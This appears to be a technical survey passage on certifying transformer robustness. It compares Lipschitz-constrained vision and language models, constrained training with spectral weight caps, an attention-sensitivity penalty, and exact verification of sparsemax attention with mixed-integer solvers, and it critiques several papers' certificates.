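Gupta and Verma trained vision transformers with L2 attention using existing margin-training methods, but could not certify a single image with any of the resulting models. Their method, CertViT, starts from trained weights instead. If a model was pre-trained with dot-product attention, they first replace that with L2 attention and train the new attention for 40 to 70 epochs, keeping the rest of the encoder frozen. They then run training images through the network and record every layer's inputs and outputs.

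Next, the method treats each layer separately, so it can process the layers in parallel. For each layer, it alternates between two steps. The first moves every weight towards zero by a fixed amount β and sets weights within β of zero to zero. With β = 0.1, a weight of 0.35 becomes 0.25 and a weight of 0.05 becomes 0. This lowers the sum of the absolute weights, which is an upper limit on the matrix's largest singular value. To preserve accuracy, the second step moves the weights towards the nearest ones that reproduce the recorded outputs within a set tolerance. Finally, Gupta and Verma fine-tune the whole network to recover lost accuracy.

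The table gives results for five datasets. The radius is 1.58 for MNIST and 36/255 for the others. Accuracy under attack is measured with a standard gradient attack at the same radius.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy | Bound on L before | Bound on L after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.6% | 97.8% | 64.2% | 54.5% | 1.4 × 10¹³ | 1.2 |
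| CIFAR-10 | 81.4% | 75.1% | 42.7% | 33.1% | 8.2 × 10¹⁶ | 9.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 55.3% | 46.2% | 21.6% | 9.1% | 6.3 × 10¹⁴ | 12.1 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 42.4% | 36.3% | 13.1% | 2.3% | 1.6 × 10²⁸ | 13.2 |
| ImageNet | 62.5% | 57.9% | 32.4% | 21.7% | 2 × 10²⁷ | 10.9 |

The ImageNet row describes the best of 14 pre-trained models, which had between 5 and 278 million parameters after the switch to L2 attention. Only the two smallest had any certified accuracy: the best model and one that reached 17.3%. Among the other 12, the lowest Lipschitz bound was 72.9, at which certifying an image would require a margin of about 14.6, and the highest was 4 × 10¹⁰. Replacing dot-product attention lowered clean accuracy by 0.1 to 1.7 points across the 14 models, and constraining the weights lowered it by another 3.7 to 5.9.

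A bound of 10.9 is surprisingly low for a transformer with 12 blocks. The bounds for its 24 residual sums multiply to at most 10.9 only if the attention and feed-forward parts have an average constant of about 0.1, assuming that the first and last layers contribute a factor of 1. Parts with such small constants would barely change their inputs, yet the model classifies ImageNet about as well as the best purpose-built Lipschitz networks. Gupta and Verma's calculation of the bound may be incomplete. They explain how they bound linear, convolutional and attention layers, but they don't mention layer normalization, which the standard software they adapted includes. If their models kept it and they left it out of the bound, the certificates are invalid, because each normalization step can magnify a change by up to 1/√κ.

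### Shifting channels instead of using attention

In *LIPSHIFT*, Menon, Franco and Günnemann (2025) removed attention. Their network, LipShiFT, is based on ShiftViT, a vision transformer that exchanges information between image positions by moving some feature channels to neighbouring positions. Later layers combine the shifted values with those already there. A shift only rearranges numbers, so it needs no weights and has a Lipschitz constant of 1.

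Menon and colleagues also changed most of the other parts. They replaced a normalization that divides by the standard deviation with CenterNorm, because the tiny constant in the denominator hindered stable training. They also replaced the feed-forward part with a linear residual layer and the GELU activation with MinMax. MinMax sorts pairs of values into a larger and a smaller one and has a Lipschitz constant of 1, compared with about 1.12 for GELU. The main version has 28 blocks and 49 million parameters, and they trained it with EMMA for 500 epochs on one graphics card.

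Training remained difficult. Models with 21 and 60 million parameters converged after about 500 epochs, but models with 109 and 195 million had not converged after 800. The learning rate had to stay in a narrow range because 0.0001 was too low for the models to converge, and 0.003 and 0.005 gave the least robust models. Certified accuracy still increased with model size.

| Dataset | Generated training images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy | Bound on L |
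|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | no | 71.8% | 65.0% | 63.2% | 192 |
| CIFAR-10 | yes | 73.6% | 66.5% | 65.2% | 427 |
| CIFAR-100 | no | 43.3% | 37.0% | 34.1% | 48 |
| CIFAR-100 | yes | 44.5% | 37.8% | 35.8% | 69 |
| Tiny ImageNet | no | 36.2% | 32.1% | 28.1% | 27 |

On CIFAR-10, LipShiFT's Lipschitz bound is 21 times as high as CertViT's, yet its certified accuracy is nearly twice as high. LipShiFT's margins must therefore be wide enough to compensate for the higher bound. With a bound of 192, certifying a prediction at a radius of 36/255 requires a margin of about 38.

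These certificates have a weakness too, because Menon and colleagues give no proof that their correction for dropout is valid. Dropout sets a random share p of internal values to zero during training, and they multiply their Lipschitz bound by 1 − p to account for it. But in PyTorch, which they used, dropout does nothing after training, so it can't make the finished network less sensitive. Without the correction, the stated radius of 36/255 would shrink to 32/255 for p = 0.1 and to 14/255 for p = 0.6. Menon and colleagues tested rates between these two values, and the highest gave the best certified accuracy, which they attribute to the correction.

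The attack results are consistent with the certificates but can't prove them. They show that a perfect verifier could raise LipShiFT's certified accuracy by at most 1 to 4 points, so the main limit is the network's own accuracy and robustness.

### Residual branches and orthogonal matrices

*Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* identifies ordinary residual branches as another obstacle. If a branch has Lipschitz constant K, the usual bound for its block is 1 + K. This bound is tight only if the branch's output changes in the same direction as its input, but two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly perpendicular. If they were exactly perpendicular, the bound would be √(1 + K²). With K = 1 and 12 blocks, the total would then be 64 instead of 4,096.

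In the paper's network, LiResNet, each branch is a single convolution, which is linear. The residual sum is then linear too, so the program can merge the direct path into the convolution and estimate the largest singular value of the result. The nonlinear step comes after the sum. In the paper's comparison of three networks with 12 blocks, 256 channels and the same loss, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 66.3% with linear branches, 60.0% with ordinary ones and 59.2% without residual connections. At 18 blocks, the linear version reached 66.6% and the ordinary one 60.1%, while the network without residual connections failed to train.

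LiResNet also extended these certificates to ImageNet, where it certified 35.0% of the 50,000 validation images. Checking all 50,000 took less than a minute.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) also drops convolutions and residual sums. Each block multiplies the channels by an orthogonal matrix, shifts one-sixteenth of them by one position in each of four directions, multiplies by further orthogonal matrices, and then takes the absolute value of three-quarters of the channels. The orthogonal matrices and shifts preserve distances and the absolute value never increases them, so the network has a Lipschitz constant of 1 without any penalty on its weights.

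An ordinary training step would destroy orthogonality, so Hu and colleagues update each matrix by multiplying it by an orthogonal matrix, the exponential of a small antisymmetric matrix. Since the steps are small, two to four terms of the exponential's series are usually accurate enough, and a correction after each epoch removes accumulated errors. The method needs little enough compute to train networks with one and two billion parameters. It also works with 16-bit numbers, although Brau and colleagues note that the validity of the Lipschitz constant then depends on the precision of the arithmetic.

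Removing the shifts reduced certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 73.2% to 53.6%. That is still well above the 33.1% that Gupta and Verma report for a transformer with L2 attention, even though the version without shifts has almost no way to relate different parts of an image. Shifting all channels also reduced certified accuracy, to 67.4%, perhaps because no channel then preserved information about where a feature came from.

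### Results at the same radius

The table gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy at a Euclidean radius of 36/255. Generated images are training examples produced by a diffusion model.

| Model | Parameters | Generated images | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CertViT, L2 attention | 4–9 million | no | 75.1 / 33.1 | 46.2 / 9.1 | 36.3 / 2.3 | 57.9 / 21.7 |
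| LipShiFT | 49 million | no | 71.8 / 63.2 | 43.3 / 34.1 | 36.2 / 28.1 | – |
| LipShiFT | 49 million | yes | 73.6 / 65.2 | 44.5 / 35.8 | – | – |
| LiResNet | 49 million (ImageNet: 86 million) | no | 81.3 / 66.9 | 55.2 / 38.3 | 44.6 / 30.6 | 45.6 / 35.0 |
| LiResNet | 49 million | yes | 82.1 / 70.1 | 55.5 / 41.5 | 46.7 / 33.6 | – |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | no | 81.5 / 71.2 | 53.3 / 41.3 | 42.5 / 32.0 | – |
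| LipNeXt | 256 million (ImageNet: 2 billion) | no | 85.0 / 73.2 | 57.4 / 44.1 | 45.5 / 35.0 | 57.0 / 41.2 |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7 / 81.7 | 63.6 / 55.2 | – | – |

The networks without attention reach the highest certified accuracy on every dataset, but CertViT's models are far smaller. On Tiny ImageNet, LipShiFT has about five times as many parameters as CertViT. Menon and colleagues conclude that LipShiFT beats CertViT there with nearly half the parameters, but they list CertViT's models at ten times their real parameter counts.

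Adding training data can raise certified accuracy about as much as adding parameters. On ImageNet, a convolutional network called BRONet reaches a certified accuracy of 40.7% with 86 million parameters and extra training images produced by a generative model. LipNeXt reaches 41.2% without generated images, but it has over 20 times as many parameters.

A radius of 36/255 is also very small for ImageNet. If the perturbation is spread evenly over an image of 224 by 224 pixels, each colour value changes by less than a tenth of one step on the 0-to-255 scale. At a radius of 1, the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt reaches 22.4% certified accuracy, compared with 14.2% for LiResNet. However, its clean accuracy falls to 41.0% because Hu and colleagues had to train a separate model for the larger radius.

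In October 2026, Brau and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had certified a transformer at radii comparable to those of convolutional models. They consider Lipschitz transformers better suited to stable training than to certification. Their assessment is too strong if it refers only to the radius, because Gupta and Verma report certificates at 36/255, the same radius as for convolutional models. It is fair if it refers to accuracy, because Gupta and Verma's certified accuracy at that radius is about half that of the best network without attention on ImageNet and less than half on CIFAR-10.

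In an appendix, *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* reports a smaller gap. A transformer with the orthogonal attention from *Certifiably Robust Transformers with 1-Lipschitz Self-Attention* has a reported certified accuracy of 56.6% on CIFAR-10, about 10 points below a LiResNet of the same width. However, if the attention bound uses the softmax constant of 1/4 that Nair disproved, the model's true certified accuracy could be much lower.

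All of these figures are for guarantees that hold with certainty. Randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a majority vote, works with any classifier, including an ordinary transformer, but its guarantee is only probabilistic. Certifying one image with an error rate of 0.1% takes about 100,000 runs of the network.

### What accounts for the gap

The same appendix contains the most direct test of attention. It compares transformers whose attention has orthogonal weight matrices with transformers that replace attention with a spatial MLP, which mixes image patches using learned weights that don't depend on the input. The table gives certified accuracy at 36/255 for models with 12 layers and 256 channels.

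| Mixing between patches | Feed-forward part | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| orthogonal attention | ordinary | 56.6% | 28.4% |
| spatial MLP | ordinary | 62.6% | 33.7% |
| spatial MLP | linear residual | 63.3% | 36.5% |
| LiResNet | – | 66.3% | 37.8% |

The top two rows differ only in attention, which accounts for 6.0 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.3 on CIFAR-100. Replacing the ordinary feed-forward part gains another 0.7 and 2.8 points. *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* suggests that loose bounds on attention are the main cause. The experiment can't confirm this, because the constraints could also have made the attention models less accurate or less robust. The paper doesn't report their accuracy under attack, which would help separate these explanations.

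Gupta and Verma also applied CertViT to convolutional networks, the better of which reached a certified accuracy of 69.1% on CIFAR-10, 36 points above the transformer. They report that an attack reduced the transformer's accuracy to 42.7%, so even a perfect verifier could have closed at most 10 points of that gap. Most of the gap is therefore a real difference in robustness. Loose bounds may still have contributed indirectly, because they can force the method to constrain the weights in ways that don't make the network more robust. The networks share a training method but differ in every part of the architecture, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of attention.

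Even without attention, the transformer-style network LipShiFT is less accurate than LiResNet on CIFAR-10. Without generated images, its clean accuracy is 9.5 points lower and its certified accuracy 3.7 points lower, although the two networks have the same number of parameters and use the same loss. The cause could be LipShiFT's architecture or its training. Menon and colleagues trained it for 500 epochs and required certificates only up to the test radius, while LiResNet was trained for 800 epochs with radii up to twice the test radius. The optimizers and batch sizes also differed.

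Tuning can have a large effect. Menon and colleagues list a later version of LiResNet, also with 49 million parameters and generated images, in which changes to the layers and training raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 70% to 78.1%. Results for a single design also vary between papers. Gupta and Verma report 49.3% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a small convolutional architecture trained with GloRo, while *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* lists 60.0% for the same architecture and training method. That difference is larger than the measured effect of attention.

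Model size also complicates comparisons. An earlier Lipschitz network, SLL, certified 65.8% on CIFAR-10 with 236 million parameters, but only 59.5% when its layers replaced those of the much smaller LiResNet. *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (2024) warns that differences in model size and training time make it hard to judge from published results which methods are best. A fair test of attention would compare models of equal size, trained on the same data and tuned to a similar degree. The appendix experiment comes closest, but it predates the improvements that raised LiResNet to 78.1%.

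## What does a small Lipschitz constant cost a language model?

L2 attention slightly lowered language models' accuracy on Penn Treebank, but it bounded only their attention layers. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025), Newhouse, Hess and colleagues enforced bounds on whole language models throughout training. On internet text, a model with a Lipschitz bound of 10 predicted 21% of tokens correctly, compared with 39% for an ordinary model. They had to let the bound rise to 10²⁶⁴ to reach 39%.

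### Capping the weights

Newhouse and colleagues measure a vector by its RMS norm, which is its Euclidean length divided by the square root of the number of coordinates. The norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can multiply the RMS norm of a vector. The distance between two sequences is the RMS norm of their difference at the token where they differ most.

How easily one can cap a matrix during training depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. The usual choice, AdamW, scales the update of each weight separately, so nobody knows in advance how large the norm of the whole update will be. Muon, a newer optimizer, makes the singular values of each update nearly equal, which limits its norm to the learning rate η. If weight decay also shrinks the matrix by a share λη at every step, a matrix of norm w has a norm after the step of at most

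w(1 − λη) + η

The norm w stops growing at 1/λ, where λ is the weight decay, so a weight decay of 0.1 limits the norm to 10. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* derives such a constraint differently, and *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) multiplies the limits of all layers to bound a whole network. But for 24 successive matrices of norm 10, this bound would be 10²⁴.

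Tighter caps need a more direct method. Spectral normalization scales down the whole matrix until its largest singular value meets the cap, which also shrinks the small singular values. Newhouse and colleagues propose a soft cap that replaces each singular value x with y = x − αx³, then replaces y with y + αy³. With α = 0.1, a singular value of 1 falls to 0.973, while one of 0.2 barely changes. They prove that a suitable α keeps a matrix trained with Muon under its cap, but have no such proof for AdamW.

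Across 2,400 training runs on small networks, Muon reached lower losses at lower Lipschitz bounds than AdamW. In one comparison, two image classifiers had 45% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but the one trained with Muon and the soft cap had a bound of 15.2, while the one trained with AdamW and weight decay had a bound of 7,619. The classifier with the lower bound also kept more of its accuracy under attack.

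### Changes to the block

The GPT-2 models described earlier lost their normalization only after training. Newhouse and colleagues leave it out from the start and rely on the weight caps for stability. They replace each residual sum with the weighted average described earlier, giving each block a weight of 1/N, where N is the number of residual connections. They also divide the attention scores by d, the length of a key, instead of √d, and the output of attention by 3:

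⅓ · softmax(QKᵀ/d) V

If the queries, keys and values all have RMS norms of at most 1, attention's Lipschitz constant is at most 1 before multiplication by the output matrix. For larger vectors, the bound grows with the product of the value norm and the larger of the query and key norms.

With RMS norms of 1, every score lies between −1 and 1, so a head can barely concentrate its attention on particular tokens, as with cosine attention at τ = 1. Weight matrices with larger norms allow sharper attention but raise the Lipschitz bound.

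### Results at three sizes

Unlike the small image classifiers above, the next largest model has attention. It is a transformer with 2 million parameters, trained to predict the next character in Shakespeare's plays. With a Lipschitz bound below 2, it reached 60% accuracy and a loss of 1.29. A standard baseline had a loss of 1.47, despite being larger and training for more steps. This doesn't show that the constraint helps, because the baseline used AdamW and may have been poorly tuned. The lowest loss, 1.20, came from a model with a bound of about 6.

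The largest models have 145 million parameters and were trained on FineWeb, a collection of internet text. Their baseline comes from a public competition to train a GPT-2-sized model as fast as possible, so it is much better tuned. The table also includes LipsFormer, which Newhouse and colleagues adapted to text.

| Model | Weight cap | Training tokens | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
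| Competition baseline | none | 0.7 billion | none | 39.4% | 3.280 |
| LipsFormer | none | 0.7 billion | 10¹³⁰ | 30.1% | 4.130 |
| Spectral normalization | 1 | 0.7 billion | 10 | 21.2% | 5.047 |
| Soft cap | 8 | 0.7 billion | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 3.567 |
| Spectral normalization | 8 | 0.7 billion | 10¹³⁴ | 36.2% | 3.582 |
| Spectral normalization | 16 | 2.8 billion | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 3.280 |

On geometric average, the model with a Lipschitz bound of 10 gives the correct token just over a sixth of the probability that the baseline does. The model that matches the baseline needed four times as much training text, so the constraint made training less efficient even at a bound of 10²⁶⁴. Training diverged when the same architecture had no weight caps.

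The bound of 10 should be about 6% higher because Newhouse and colleagues apply the same correction twice. They divide the activation function by 1.1289 so that its slope never exceeds 1, but then divide the feed-forward bound by 1.1289 again. With spectral normalization, weight norms also exceeded their caps by around 10% in practice, so a certificate has to use the norms of the trained model.

### What a bound of 10²⁶⁴ is worth

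Even a bound of 10 certifies little here, because it limits the average change over the vocabulary. With about 50,000 possible tokens, as in GPT-2, a change of RMS norm 1 could be a shift of more than 200 in a single token's score. A margin of 3 therefore certifies that each embedding can move by about 0.001, or 0.1% of its maximum RMS norm, without changing the predicted token. The weights of the final layer could give a tighter certificate, but Newhouse and colleagues report no certified radii.

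With a Lipschitz constant of 10²⁶⁴, the same margin certifies a radius of about 10⁻²⁶⁶. Different 32-bit floating-point numbers are at least 10⁻⁴⁵ apart, so the certified region contains no other input that a 32-bit program could represent.

Most of this bound comes from attention. With weight norms of 16, a feed-forward part can magnify its input by a factor of up to 227, which averaging reduces to 10.4 per layer. After eleven such layers, the limit on the size of the internal vectors exceeds 10¹¹. The bound for the next attention layer contains the square of this limit, over 10²². The twelve feed-forward parts contribute only about 10¹³ to the total.

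Internal values on real text stayed far below these limits. In a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest was 160, compared with 148,480 in the competition baseline. The network's true sensitivity may therefore be far below its bound, although small internal values don't measure sensitivity directly. Proving that the vectors stay small would not be enough for a certificate either. Even if all of them had an RMS norm of 1, the same formula would allow a constant of 16⁴ = 65,536 for each attention part and about 10⁴¹ for the twelve averages combined.

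Multiplying norms also assumes that each layer most stretches the direction that the previous layer stretched most. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) describes a correction for this in networks without residual connections. If those directions are random and one singular value dominates each matrix, the correction shrinks the bound by a factor of about π for each pair of successive wide layers. For 24 matrices, the total reduction is a factor of about 10¹¹. The reduction is smaller if many singular values are close to the largest, as they may be after capping.

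*A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) found that the Lipschitz numbers of GPT-2-like models stayed fairly stable as depth increased from 6 to 96 layers. This suggests that a model's actual sensitivity need not grow with depth the way a product of layer bounds does.

### Representation or training?

A small constant doesn't by itself rule out good predictions. Suppose any two token embeddings are at least 1 apart in RMS norm and each desired score varies by at most 10 across texts. A standard result on extending Lipschitz functions then guarantees that some function with a constant of 10 gives exactly those scores on every text. The loss of accuracy must therefore come from what transformers can represent under the constraint, or from how researchers bound their Lipschitz constants and train them.

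Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, address representation with a redesigned transformer. Its feed-forward layer is

x − τWᵀ max(0, Wx + b), with 0 ≤ τ ≤ 2/‖W‖²

and its attention layer is

x − η Σ aⱼAyⱼ, with 0 ≤ η ≤ 2/max ‖Ay‖²

Here x is the token the layer updates, the yⱼ are the context tokens, and the weights aⱼ are the softmax of the scores x · Ayⱼ. The same matrix A produces both the scores and the values, so the derivative of the attention layer with respect to x is the identity minus η times the weighted covariance matrix of the vectors Ayⱼ. The eigenvalues of that covariance matrix lie between 0 and max ‖Ay‖², so the eigenvalues of the derivative lie between −1 and 1. For a fixed context, the layer, including its residual connection, therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1.

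The theorem covers functions that output a single number, on a closed and bounded set of tokens, with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 in x and at most C in the context, for any C > 0. Furuya and colleagues measure the distance between two contexts as Vuckovic and colleagues do, by how far tokens must move on average to turn one context into the other. They prove that for every such function and every error ε > 0, some transformer of this type meets the same two limits and stays within ε of the function everywhere.

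For language, C would have to be large. Replacing one word among 1,000 with a word at distance 1 moves the context by at most 0.001 on average. If that word is "not" and a score has to change by 5, C must be at least 5,000.

The theorem also doesn't establish how wide or deep the transformer has to be, or whether training would find it. The proof takes maxima and minima of functions, which requires outputs that can be put in order, so it doesn't extend to vectors such as the tens of thousands of scores a language model outputs. The theorem guarantees a small constant for the whole network but doesn't limit the individual norms of the first and last maps, so a verifier that multiplies layer norms might still compute a large constant. Furuya and colleagues add that the permitted step size η depends on the range of each layer's inputs, which is hard to determine in practice.

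The evidence that training and bounding methods matter is better. Switching LipsFormer from AdamW to Muon raised its accuracy on internet text from 22.7% to 30.1%. *Duality, Weight Decay, and Metrized Deep Learning* (Newhouse, 2025), a thesis from two months before the paper, reported bounds of 4, 600 and 10²⁷⁴ at about the same three accuracies for which the paper reported 2, 10 and 10²⁶⁴. The Shakespeare models also reached their reported losses only when each residual layer's learning rate was half that of the next layer, and Newhouse and colleagues don't know why. A 145-million-parameter model with a bound of 10 could probably exceed 21% accuracy, but these results don't show by how much.

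### Constrained training in 2026

Later work on weight constraints mostly aims to make training faster or more stable. *Controlled LLM Training on Spectral Sphere* constrains the norms of both the weights and their updates, because Muon controls the updates but lets the weights drift. *Learning in Transformers under Spectral Constraints* finds that the largest singular values of the attention and feed-forward output matrices grow rapidly early in training, and that Muon suppresses this growth. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Makes It Possible*, use what they call a Lipschitz-Optimizer to help language models learn artificially scrambled languages.

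*How to build and train your recurrent-depth model* (Pethick, 2026) comes closer to certification by deriving bounds for SwiGLU, a feed-forward design common in current language models. SwiGLU multiplies two functions of the same input, so its sensitivity grows with the size of the input, which must be normalized first. The bound depends on the largest singular value of each matrix and on the length of the longest row in the two matrices that feed the product. The paper recommends a balance between the limits on singular values and row length. With that balance, a Lipschitz constant of 1 requires those two matrices to have singular values of at most about 0.26 when the vectors have 768 numbers, the hidden layer is four times as wide, and Pethick's normalization is used with a limit of 1.

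Pethick's optimizer, Sparrow, limits both the rows and the singular values of its updates, and it trained a small language model faster than Muon did. On an artificial classification task, adding the row limit to the singular-value limit raised the median certified radius by 20% at 70% accuracy. The row limit made no difference when only a few rows of the target network mattered.

### Penalizing sensitivity instead

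Bouri and colleagues leave the architecture alone and add a penalty to the training loss. For each attention layer, they use interval arithmetic to bound how fast every output coordinate can change with every input coordinate. Their method, the Attention-Regularized Transformer (ART), then minimizes

(1 − λ) · classification loss + λ · sum of all these bounds

They fine-tuned BERT to classify film reviews (IMDB) and to judge whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI). The table gives accuracy without an attack and under three attacks that alter words, each tested on 1,000 examples.

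| Task | Model | No attack | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | ordinary BERT | 92.1% | 10.3% | 5.8% | 5.3% |
| | ART | 91.9% | 85.3% | 72.9% | 78.3% |
| QNLI | ordinary BERT | 90.6% | 5.8% | 3.5% | 10.9% |
| | ART | 90.7% | 64.5% | 43.4% | 42.3% |

The penalty barely lowers clean accuracy and adds about 1% to the training time on IMDB. On CIFAR-10, a small vision transformer with ART had 85.1% clean accuracy and 48.3% accuracy under a gradient attack that could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. An ordinary transformer had 87.1% and 22.4%, and one with L2 attention had 79.7% and 13.4%. A finite Lipschitz constant for attention evidently doesn't make a network robust by itself.

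The penalty can also fall without any change in the network's behaviour. It covers the output of attention before the final output matrix, so training could make it 1,000 times smaller by dividing the value matrix by 1,000 and multiplying the output matrix by 1,000. The sum of the bounds in one layer of a vision transformer fell from 833 to 0.04, but part of that drop could come from this kind of rescaling.

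Bouri and colleagues also report certified accuracies of 99.4% on IMDB and 98.8% on QNLI for embedding changes of up to 0.1. These figures exceed the clean accuracies in the table, so they can't be certified accuracies in the usual sense. They count predictions that supposedly stay the same, whether right or wrong. In the appendix, a test of different values of λ gives clean accuracies above 99% for most IMDB models, which conflicts with the 91.9% in the main results.

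The certificates also don't prove that predictions are stable. The formula limits how far the score of the predicted class can fall, but not how far other scores can rise. It assumes that the input affects the prediction only through a single attention layer, although BERT has twelve, with residual connections around them. It also uses the classifier's gradient at the original input, but the proof requires the gradient at an unknown point between the original and altered inputs. ART guarantees a bound on each attention layer over a given set of inputs, but the evidence that its predictions are robust comes only from attacks.

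## Does a piecewise-linear replacement for softmax allow exact verification?

An exact solver doesn't need a Lipschitz bound, but the linear arithmetic it uses can't express the exponentials in softmax. Sparsemax, a piecewise-linear substitute, removes the exponentials. Researchers have used it to compute exact robustness radii for a transformer with about 1,600 neurons. The products in attention remain, which is a main reason exact methods have not reached much larger models.

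### How sparsemax works

Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, wanted attention that could ignore some tokens completely. Softmax can't do this because its weights are always positive. Sparsemax takes a list of scores z and returns the closest list of non-negative weights that add up to one:

sparsemax(z) = the p that minimizes ‖p − z‖², where pᵢ ≥ 0 and p₁ + … + pₙ = 1

The solution subtracts the same threshold τ from every score and replaces negative results by zero:

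pᵢ = max(zᵢ − τ, 0)

To find τ, a program follows three steps:

1. Sort the scores from largest to smallest, z₍₁₎ ≥ z₍₂₎ ≥ … ≥ z₍ₙ₎.
2. Find the largest k for which 1 + k·z₍ₖ₎ > z₍₁₎ + … + z₍ₖ₎. This is the number of tokens with a positive weight.
3. Set τ = (z₍₁₎ + … + z₍ₖ₎ − 1)/k.

If the scores are 1, 0.6 and −0.4, the test succeeds for k = 2 because 1 + 2 · 0.6 = 2.2 is greater than 1.6. It fails for k = 3 because 1 − 3 · 0.4 = −0.2 is less than 1.2. So two tokens get a positive weight, and τ = (1.6 − 1)/2 = 0.3.

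| Score | Softmax weight | Sparsemax weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| −0.4 | 0.13 | 0 |

As long as the same tokens keep a positive weight, τ and the weights are linear functions of those tokens' scores. Each set of such tokens gives one linear piece, so there are 7 pieces for three tokens and 1,023 for ten. With two tokens, if the first score minus the second is t, the weight on the first token is (t + 1)/2, cut off at 0 and 1, whereas softmax gives a smooth S-shaped curve.

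### What a solver can encode

A mixed-integer solver works with linear equations and inequalities in which some variables may only be 0 or 1. These binary variables express choices. To encode y = max(0, x) for x between −M and M, the solver needs one binary variable b and four inequalities:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ M·b, y ≤ x + M(1 − b)

The constraints force y = x if b is 1 and y = 0 if b is 0. A threshold test can be encoded in much the same way. Sorting n numbers takes an n-by-n grid of binary variables with a single 1 in each row and column, which assigns every number its place in the order. Sparsemax needs only these operations and division by k. Softmax, by contrast, uses an exponential, which no finite number of linear pieces can reproduce exactly.

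Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) note in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* that verifying piecewise-linear networks is NP-complete, so a solver can always finish in principle. For networks with sigmoid or tanh functions, they prove that the question of whether any algorithm always finishes with the right answer is equivalent to a problem Alfred Tarski posed in the 1950s. Tarski asked whether an algorithm can decide every statement about real numbers built from addition, multiplication, comparison and the exponential function. The answer is yes if Schanuel's conjecture in number theory is true, and Berarducci and Gallinaro (2026) still had to assume that conjecture in *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field*. Softmax over two scores is a sigmoid of their difference, so softmax attention very likely raises the same problem. A sparsemax transformer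 is verifiable in principle, even though its attention multiplies variables together, because statements with only addition, multiplication and comparison are decidable.

In practice, the gap is narrower. *Verisig* (2018) argues that the problem for sigmoid networks becomes decidable if every constraint may be off by a small fixed amount, and commercial solvers allow such errors anyway. Gurobi, a widely used solver, works in finite-precision arithmetic and satisfies constraints only to within tolerances, according to its *Constraints* page. Older versions replaced an exponential with a piecewise-linear approximation, according to the *GRBaddgenconstrExp* page. The newer method, described in the *Nonlinear Constraints* chapter, repeatedly splits the variables' ranges into smaller boxes until it finds the global optimum. Gurobi treats non-convex products of variables the same way.

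A sparsemax transformer still has many such products in its scores and outputs, and Liu and colleagues identify them as a main difficulty. A solver that has to split boxes for the products could in principle do the same for softmax, so the practical case for sparsemax depends on how much time it saves. The exponentials can also be handled without replacing softmax. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) bounds unmodified softmax attention typically 4 to 20 times more tightly than CROWN-family verifiers.

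### Exact radii for a lane-departure warning system

Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Are Transformers More Robust?*, used sparsemax in a small transformer that warns of lane departures. The input is one second of a car's motion on a German motorway, taken from drone recordings and divided into ten time steps. Each step is a token with 14 numbers, including the distance to the lane centre, speed, acceleration and the time to collision with surrounding vehicles. The network predicts whether the car will leave its lane within the next second and, if so, on which side and when. It has one or two layers, each with two attention heads of dimension 4.

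They trained versions with sparsemax and softmax under three normalization settings. For comparison, they also trained feed-forward networks of similar size, in which a small ReLU network replaces attention. A timing prediction counts as correct if it is within 0.1 seconds.

| Network | Normalization | Direction, 1 layer | Timing, 1 layer | Direction, 2 layers | Timing, 2 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
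| Sparsemax | standard | 98.01% | 87.24% | 98.50% | 91.49% |
| | centring only | 98.31% | 88.46% | 98.52% | 91.39% |
| | none | 98.34% | 90.38% | 98.54% | 92.31% |
| Softmax | standard | 98.01% | 87.11% | 98.55% | 91.88% |
| | centring only | 97.95% | 87.56% | 98.61% | 91.52% |
| | none | 98.21% | 88.03% | 98.64% | 91.21% |
| Feed-forward, ReLU | standard | 97.62% | 83.81% | 97.81% | 84.70% |
| | centring only | 97.46% | 83.55% | 97.89% | 85.04% |
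| | none | 97.68% | 84.27% | 97.92% | 84.81% |

Sparsemax is about as accurate as softmax here. It matches or slightly beats softmax with one layer and is at most 0.4 points behind with two. Removing the division or the whole normalization doesn't hurt accuracy either. These are the best results for each configuration, so differences of a few tenths of a point may be due to chance.

For verification, Liao and colleagues used a one-layer model with centring-only normalization. They used Gurobi to find the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted direction, which gives the exact robustness radius at that input. They perturbed only the last time step, except its two binary features, so 12 of the 140 input numbers could change. Even so, the problem had about 4,000 linear constraints, 700 quadratic constraints, 400 other constraints such as maxima and absolute values, and 2,500 binary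 variables.

Most of the binary variables probably come from sorting. With ten tokens and two heads, there are 20 lists of ten scores, and each list needs a grid of 100. That makes 2,000, plus another 200 for the threshold tests. A leaner encoding should be possible. Martins and Astudillo point out that only one value of τ makes the weights add up to one, so the solver could skip the sorting and simply require

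pᵢ = max(zᵢ − τ, 0) and p₁ + … + pₙ = 1

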